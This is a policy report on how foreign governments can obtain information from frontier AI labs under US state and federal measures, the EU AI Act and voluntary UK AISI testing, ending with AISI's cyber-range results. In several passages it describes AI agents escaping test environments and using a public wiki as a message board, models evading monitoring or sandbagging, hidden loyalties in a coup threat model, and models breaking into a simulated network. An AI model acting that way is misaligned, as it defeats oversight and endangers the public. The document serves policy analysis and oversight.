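| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Take from the final text |
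| When it applies | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Take from the final text |

The Illinois column has little detail because most accounts of SB 315 focus on its audits. SB 315's other terms may not match California's or New York's.

SB 53 comes closest to collecting what an outside government would want to know about internal deployment. Normally every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office can therefore learn of a concern about a model that the developer has not announced. But the developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary. It doesn't have to supply the underlying tests or a list of all its internal models, so a developer that left a model out of its assessment could leave it out of the summary too.

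California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a test, so a lab could argue that it did not have to report a similar case to California. The fines are also small relative to revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties, and a far smaller share for the leading labs.

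Congress could still override these laws, though it has refused before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes both events. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, which stays in force until Congress displaces it, a court blocks it or the state repeals it.

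The White House has also tried to stop such laws before they pass. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office. In February 2026 the White House told a leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author and the president were both Republicans, so party rivalry doesn't explain the opposition. A host government may therefore oppose the collection of information that other governments would want.

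### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override all three state laws on frontier developers. The draft would also have established CAISI in statute, making it harder for a president acting alone to abolish or redirect it.

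In July two members of the group, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new under secretary in the Commerce Department who would receive incident reports and registrations and license the organisations that audit labs. The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing their own new requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

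That part is now changing. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which states could keep any law that protects people more strongly than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. These requirements would give the government a legal claim to figures that labs now publish only when they choose. But Trahan has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

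A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the department, with fines of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents that occur outside structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill would therefore probably not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

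Neither bill had become law by the end of November. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the new Congress, Democrats will control both chambers while Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for regulating frontier models, but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. An outside government would be unwise to plan around either bill's reporting duties before it becomes law.

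### What an outside government can claim

None of these channels gives a foreign government a right to what a lab tells American officials.

| Channel | Who receives the lab's information | What an outside government can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under the June 2026 order | The NSA and other federal agencies | Whatever Washington agrees to pass on |
| CAISI testing agreements | CAISI and its parent institute | Public assessments, if CAISI resumes them |
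| White House Accord | A committee of the company's own board | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| State laws | State offices; the public, for some documents | Published safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | A Commerce Department under secretary; the public, for some documents | Published safety frameworks |

The June order states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. Public records requests are also of little help to foreign governments. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request federal records, but it bars intelligence agencies such as the NSA from releasing any to a foreign government. California exempts the labs' incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. It allows officials to share them with the state's legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government,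 but does not list foreign governments as recipients.

The state laws require labs to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports online, where any government can read them. The labs write these documents themselves, so they have the same faults as other self-disclosure. However, California can fine a large developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, a safeguard that foreign readers of voluntary reports do not have.

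### The case for oversight by one government

Other governments have a serious argument for leaving the supervision of American labs to the United States and trusting it to warn them. The first reason is that the United States has more legal power over the labs. Congress can require a lab to report, prosecutors can demand its records, and agents with a warrant can search its buildings. A foreign government can restrict sales in its own market or ask the lab to cooperate. The June export controls showed how quickly Washington can take a model out of use.

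A proper test of whether a model can break into military networks may require classified information about how those networks are defended and which attacks other states have prepared. NSA staff have the clearances to use this information, which most foreign testers lack. NSA staff can also discuss the results with people who can fix the weaknesses.

A single supervisor is also easier to hold responsible, because legislators, courts and voters know whose decision to question. If six governments each review part of a lab's work, each may assume that another checked the dangerous part.

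Finally, some information about frontier models is itself dangerous, including the code-breaking and research methods that labs have already withheld. The Congressional Research Service warns that even federal systems holding sensitive model details would be a target for attackers. Copying the files to five allied governments would create five more targets, and attackers would need to breach only the least secure one.

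These are good reasons for a host government to be the main supervisor. But other governments can rely on it only if it also uses its powers, keeps using them under the next president, and shares what it finds. The American record is weak on all three.

Washington has legal power over the labs, but the June order makes participation voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. When officials did compel Anthropic, they had published no criteria, so neither the company nor America's allies could predict what would lead to the next restriction. The lack of published rules also weakens accountability, because legislators cannot easily ask whether the agencies followed a secret framework. Several senators have had to write to the administration for basic facts about it.

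### What can go wrong inside the host government

Classification can keep an ally from learning that a problem exists, even when the ally does not need the technical details. De Mooy compares this with export controls. For decades the United States published the technical thresholds at which products needed a licence, such as the length of encryption keys, but kept its methods of assessment classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review and keeping the tests themselves secret. It has instead chosen to withhold the whole framework, which goes well beyond what protecting dangerous knowledge requires.

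The host government also wants its labs to succeed. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) lists keeping the United States the global leader in AI among the aims of the June order. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA's director, who decides whether a model is dangerous enough for review, leads an agency that would benefit from using it. The government also has a financial interest. The trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government about $561 billion in extra tax revenue through 2035. Finance ministries notice figures like this, though this one rests on the group's own assumptions.

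American security officials may not always play down risks. Within the administration, the main argument for a longer review was national security, and the cut from 90 days to 30 was a compromise with officials who opposed regulation. Agencies that expect to use a model on their own networks also have a reason to find its faults. But an ally can't tell which consideration prevailed in a given case, because it sees neither the test results nor the argument over them.

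Policy has changed often enough to make long-term reliance risky. Trump ended compulsory reporting in January 2025, so a foreign ministry that had arranged to receive summaries of the 2023 reports would have lost them in a single day. He then took what NHPR calls a hands-off approach until June 2026. In May he abandoned a draft with the 90-day review, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access* reported, before signing the 30-day version in June. Later that month the Commerce Department imposed its controls on Anthropic, and in September Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". A statute would be more dependable than executive orders and voluntary accords, which are easy to undo, but none of the federal bills has become law yet.

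Turnover in CAISI's leadership raises doubts about whether the host government has the staff to do the job. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since then. The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported in November that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear the arrangement will let politicians soften the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre money and attention. A foreign reader can't tell which is happening because CAISI has stopped publishing.

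The NSA is much larger than CAISI and may have all the specialists it needs, but its role under the June order is to look for hacking ability. CAISI's weakness therefore matters most for other risks, such as biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control. The order provided no new money for any of the work.

A host government might also restrict a model for political reasons. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models while fighting the company in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk". The Center accepts that the controls may have been justified, and that another administration might have done the same. But it is concerned that when the process is secret, outsiders cannot distinguish justified controls from an attempt to punish a critic or help a company in which the president's family had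 invested. An ally told that a model was "restricted for security reasons" would have to decide whether to believe it.

### When officials and a lab act together

As a supervisor, the host government might be biased, short of staff or reluctant to share information. It could also take part in the wrongdoing. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025.

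Their argument starts from the fact that nobody has been able to seize or hold a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries and engineers to keep the power on, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems become able to do that work, a small group would no longer need most of those people's cooperation.

They describe three ways this could happen. The leaders of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone who controls a model's training could give it a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally until whoever it secretly serves needs it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design while everyone else had much weaker ones.

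A head of government and a lab's executives could each offer something the other needs, since the lab has the models and the government has the armed forces, legal authority and the power to classify information. Together they could classify the most capable model, give a few loyal officials a version without safeguards, and tell allies that a full review had found no concerns. Every statement that reached an outside government could be official and still be false, and more reports from the same officials would repeat the deception.

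This argument describes what could happen and is not evidence that any American official or lab has planned it. It also depends on AI systems that can replace large numbers of skilled people, which is more than the labs' published figures show today. But the labs' internal models are the ones that would matter here, and outsiders know least about them. If oversight arrangements take years to negotiate, it would be unwise to wait for proof that the capability exists before starting.

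Foreign oversight would only partly solve the problem. A hidden loyalty is designed to survive testing, so a visiting team with a few weeks' access might well miss it. Another government could also misuse whatever it was given, for example if its intelligence service received a powerful model without safeguards. Congress, the courts, employees and rival labs can all expose a plot within the United States, and they are closer to the evidence. An outside government would add independence, because an American president cannot dismiss its inspectors or classify their report, although he can refuse to let them in.

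The danger of leaks is a reason to choose carefully what to share. To notice a dangerous concentration of power, other governments would need to know who can use a lab's strongest models, which versions lack safeguards, and whose instructions the models are trained to follow. They would not need the models' weights, the training methods, or instructions for breaking into a bank.

The same approach would help with ordinary supervision. De Mooy argues that classification should protect specific technical findings but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. An ally could ask for those three facts about every model that enters the American review, and none of them would help an attacker much. With those facts in September, British officials would have known which models were under review and when the Americans had finished, and could have decided whether to warn their own network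 operators in the meantime. The facts alone would not have let AISI test the models that Washington had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back.

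## Demanding information as a condition of selling in a market

The European Union can set terms for any company that wants European customers, even a laboratory in San Francisco, where the EU has no authority. Under its AI Act, it uses this power to obtain documents, test results and access to models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on frontier models through its AI Office. National regulators do not hold these powers but can ask the Commission to use them.

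The rules apply to the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI model", one that can do many kinds of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A company anywhere in the world becomes a provider by developing such a model and placing it on the EU market. If it has no base in the EU, Article 54 requires it to appoint a representative there to keep its documents and answer the AI Office.

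### What the Act requires

Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. A lab can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk.

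Article 52 gives the lab two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or after the lab learns that it will. Labs reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so they can often give notice before the run ends. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, so governments outside the EU would at least learn the models' names.

Every provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the buildings that house it. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties still apply when a provider releases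 the model under an open licence.

So far the AI Office is relying on documents the lab wrote. Article 91 lets the Commission demand those documents and any further information it needs to judge whether the lab is complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces these conditions.

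The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, and for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". They can also make the lab switch off logging that would record their work, because the logs could show the lab which weaknesses the regulator was looking for.

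The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the lab, or with another provider, in at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have done so under agreements with the labs.

Under Article 78, Commission officials may request only what is strictly necessary, must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and must delete data they no longer need. These protections give labs more reason to answer fully, but they also mean that a ministry in Lisbon or Warsaw cannot expect to read a lab's file just because the AI Office has one.

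Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or, if its worldwide annual turnover is above €500 million, up to 3% of that turnover. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that providers can also be fined for giving incomplete or misleading answers and for refusing access to a model. Under Article 93, the Commission can also order a lab that breaks the rules to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU.

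### What signatories of the Code send, and when

The Act does not specify how a lab should test for loss of control or what a risk assessment should contain. Independent experts supplied these details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a lab a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a chapter on safety and security that applies only to models with systemic risk.

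| What a signatory sends the AI Office | When |
|---|---|
| Its safety framework | Within five business days of adopting or updating it; the lab must adopt it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market |
| A Model Report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards | By the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office finds the lab is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
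| An updated Model Report | When the risks change materially, and at least every six months for the lab's most capable models on the market, with some exceptions |
| Reports of serious incidents | By deadlines that depend on the harm |

The AI Office should receive the framework and Model Report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The Model Report must explain why the lab considers the risks acceptable and include any available reports from outside evaluators. It must also describe how the lab has used the model, including to develop or monitor other models. A government that receives only the public system card may learn much less about internal deployment.

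Most of these deadlines depend on the date of sale, so the lab largely decides when the AI Office sees its evidence. Officials there may read the full case for a model's safety on the day customers start using it.

The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories of the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign at all. The first list contained no Chinese lab. Companies can join later, so officials should check the current list. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content.

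Labs that haven't signed the Code have the same legal duties as those that have. They must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, carry out the work that Article 55 requires, and show that their own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access. The AI Office can expect a Model Report from a signatory by a fixed date, but it may have to ask a company like Meta, which hasn't signed, for the equivalent evidence.

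### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

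One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. Another set, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies because they had not published the required summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The figure of 30 is therefore a poor guide to how many frontier labs were questioned about safety.

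On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, but the Commission did not say whether it had sent OpenAI or Anthropic a formal request. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, that the AI Office had found these insufficient, and that it had then sent formal requests.

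The Commission sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that labs had reported incidents, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the labs did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Fines for incomplete answers can't make a lab report what it has not noticed.

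The November questions covered the number of incidents, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had since changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. By asking both companies the same questions, the Commission can look for gaps in either account, which would be hard to do from their separate public statements.

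Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on anonymous sources, and the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had requested information under Article 91 but had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine.

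The Commission will need people and equipment, as well as a legal right, to run an evaluation. It is building secure test environments so that it need not rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers. A whistleblower could tell the Commission about a model or test that a lab had left out of its answers.

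Some campaigners and members of the European Parliament think this is still too little. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on labs' own declarations, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The record so far supports them, because the Commission has shown that it can get labs to answer questions but not yet that it can verify their answers.

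### How long the EU waited for Mythos

The EU's efforts to test Anthropic's Mythos show how little a market regulator can do before its powers apply. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 partner organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix software weaknesses. AISI also had access, but no EU body did.

European Commission officials went to San Francisco in late May to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. The White House had recently rejected Anthropic's plan to give the model to several dozen more organisations, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Some headlines implied that the EU already had the model, including Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos*, although the article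 itself said that the terms were still open.

The two sides still had to agree on what ENISA could do with the model and how much access Anthropic would gain to European systems while the model ran. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* mentions the second issue, which any government should expect to face. If an agency tests a model on its own network while the model runs on the lab's computers, the lab may see details of that network and its weaknesses.

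In June, American export controls restricted foreign access to Mythos, which complicated the talks. Late that month the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the successor to the Preview, to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026), while foreign institutions were still waiting for access.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that access came three months after the model's release to selected partners. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported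 that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The Commission has confirmed access only to Mythos 5, so an EU body may never have tested the Preview. The access came through negotiation. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the Commission did not announce that it had invoked Article 92. Britain had no comparable law, but it had a team that Anthropic already worked with, and it got the Preview about five months before the EU got Mythos 5. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Act, because the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on such models until August.

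### Models that stay inside the lab

Whether the Act covers a model that a lab uses only internally is unsettled. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments on each side and treats the question as open. The answer depends largely on the phrase "placing on the market", which Article 3 defines as first supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

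On a narrow reading, the Act does not cover a model that only a lab's own staff in California use, because the lab has supplied it to nobody in Europe. Article 2(8) supports this reading by excluding research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as does the definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Lawyers have made this argument about the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test.

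A broader reading relies on recital 97, part of the Act's introductory text. The recital exempts a company's own model only when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Commission's 2025 guidelines follow the recital's limits on the exemption in one respect, by treating a model as placed on the market when its internal use is essential to a product or service for others.

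The text on notification also supports the broader reading. The Act calls for a lab to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which may happen during training. That would make little sense if the Act did not cover a model until the lab sold it. Some of the risks the Act names, such as a model copying itself or training other models, could also arise before any sale.

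The broader reading has a weakness, though, because EU courts can use a recital to interpret a law but not to create a duty that the articles do not contain. A lab could argue that "always" refers only to models already on the market and cannot override the exemption for research.

The Commission seems to prefer the broader reading. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and her officials have asked labs whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape, which is largely a question about testing. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that is true only if the broader reading is right.

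Suppose a lab trains two models, both above the threshold. Staff use the first from January to June, and the lab puts it on sale in the EU on 1 July. The lab uses the second for research for years and never releases it.

| Stage | Narrow reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training crosses 10²⁵ operations in November | No duty, although the wording on notification points the other way | The lab notifies the Commission within two weeks |
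| Staff use the first model from January to June | The Commission has no claim to test results or incident reports | The lab must assess risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents |
| The first model goes on sale on 1 July | The duties begin | The duties continue |
| The lab never releases the second model | No duty | Covered if it is essential to a product or service for others, or perhaps because its risk is systemic |

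The six months of internal use are realistic. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. If the lab in the example has signed the Code, its Model Report should describe its internal use of the model under either reading, because the model is now on sale. But the AI Office would receive the report in July, too late to warn anyone about an accident in February.

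The second model's legal position depends on how staff use it. If it produced the training data for a chatbot on sale in France, or checks the chatbot's answers, the Commission could argue that it is essential to that product. If researchers use it only to explore new ideas, the lab could rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. That exemption is harder to claim if the legal department also uses the model.

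The Commission may be able to avoid the dispute by asking about the chatbot. Article 91 covers information needed to judge whether the chatbot's provider is complying, and this could include which other models helped to train or monitor the chatbot. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could take a similar approach to the summer's break-ins, treating them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Either way, the Commission would have to know enough about the unreleased model to ask the right question.

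Labs sometimes report incidents while this legal dispute is unresolved. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report after its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen notes that Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Filing a report doesn't settle whether the law required it, since a company can file one without conceding that it had to.

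Until the Commission adopts a decision and the courts uphold it, governments outside the EU should assume that EU officials have a firm legal claim to information about a model only once the lab sells it in Europe, and should not count on the EU for information about models that never go on sale.

### What a market is worth as leverage

Labs have cooperated with the EU so far. Several of the largest signed the Code, and Virkkunen said the companies had answered the initial requests. A company with many European customers has good reason to cooperate, because answering questions costs far less than losing those customers.

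A lab can also delay or cancel a European launch. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the regulatory environment there. A lab that holds a product back gives up some revenue, but on the narrow reading it avoids having to tell the AI Office about the model. The EU therefore has the weakest claim to information about a model that a lab won't sell because it considers the model too dangerous or too valuable for its own research.

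The Commission's strongest penalty is to order a lab to withdraw a model, but this would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model and would have to replace it quickly. Officials would probably hesitate to do this over a late document, and the labs know it. A fine is easier to impose, although it could bring a dispute with Washington, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

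Smaller countries that copied the AI Act would have less leverage than the EU. If a country provides 1% of a lab's worldwide sales, a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover equals three years of sales there, and the lab would probably leave rather than pay. If a market provides 20% of sales, the same fine equals about eight weeks of sales there, and leaving would cost much more than complying.

A small country would do better to ask for something the lab has already prepared. It could require any lab that sells to its public services to supply the Model Report it sent to the AI Office, with the most sensitive technical details removed. The lab would have little reason to object to the work of writing it, though it might object to another government holding a copy. Several countries could set this condition together, so that a lab that refused would lose all their contracts.

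Even then, the country would need a few people who could read the report critically and the money to keep them. It would also have to be willing to buy a different model if the lab refused. A health ministry that already runs its hospitals on one lab's system may have little left to bargain with, so it should ask for the report before it signs the contract.

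## Negotiating voluntary access to unreleased models

AISI has no law like the EU's AI Act to rely on, so it depends on labs agreeing to give it pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before the public can use it, and labs can withdraw that permission.

The value of an agreement depends largely on access depth, or how much the testers may see. One lab may give testers little more access than a paying customer gets, while another lets them read its records and question its engineers.

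### What testers can learn at each depth

| What the lab opens to testers | What they can find out | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product behaves, and how much work it takes to misuse it | Whether the model could do the tasks it refuses |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for the lab's own staff, or for a thief | How well the safeguards would hold |
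| Details of the safeguards | Where a well-informed attacker would get through | How the lab itself uses the model |
| Internal records and staff | Which models the lab uses, for what, and whether its controls work | Whether a model is hiding an ability |
| Model internals | Signs of hidden abilities or aims | Anything that current methods can't detect |

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether a new model could break into an electricity company's network. If it asks through the public interface, the model will probably refuse, and the ministry won't know whether the model lacks the skill or a filter stopped it. If the lab supplies a version with the filters off, testers can watch the model try. AISI often works this way. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute disables some safety filters to see what models can do, including whether criminals could misuse them for cyberattacks.

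That test shows how dangerous an unguarded copy would be. To judge how easily a criminal could get the same help from the product, testers need to know how its safeguards work, including the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers early safeguards, classifier data and non-public configurations of its models at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

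None of this shows whether the lab's own staff let the model operate on real networks, or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved. The ministry can learn that from records and interviews. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, so it has had at least some access of this kind. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a lab, would have it continuously.

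Model internals are a model's weights and the activity inside it as it runs. They would matter if the model had failed the electricity test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Methods for detecting sandbagging are still experimental, and AISI compared ten of them in an exercise it reported in December 2025.

### What AISI's agreements give it

In 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak obtained commitments to pre-release access from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic (All Tech Is Human, *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*). AISI has since announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In October 2025, the AI minister told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models (Narayan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

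The government says much less about individual models. An MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested. The public therefore can't list the models AISI has missed.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel access, and that Parliament would have to legislate to give it one. According to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in February 2025 that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory. Twenty-one months later, AISI still depended on labs granting access voluntarily.

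AISI also can't stop a release. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, reported by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. The complaint is hard to assess because the government hasn't explained what happened. AISI may have missed the problem, xAI may have ignored a warning, or AISI may never have had access to that version of Grok.

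### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest test yet of whether a model can break into a computer network. The test imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*.

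The network had three separately administered parts, for the company's offices, system management and research. Its defences included signed or encrypted internal traffic, protective software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike in earlier tests of this kind, AISI did not plant a route to the goal.

Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the network. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research section, and gave it no hints. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can sometimes use in place of the password.

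| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

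Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still manage that about one time in twenty. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol and the fall of about 60% in median cost between the two Astra models are both too large to be explained by luck. AISI also saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

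AISI published a long list of caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards and a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulated network. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems, and nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

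The institute nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported, because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. That is a fair description of what the models can do once inside a network like this one, but it overstates their ability to get in, since the faulty router let them skip that step. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

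Irregular, a private evaluator, had found clearer limits in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. The two evaluations differ too much for their numbers to be compared directly, but reading both gives an official reason not to tell a minister that GPT-6 Astra can break into any system.

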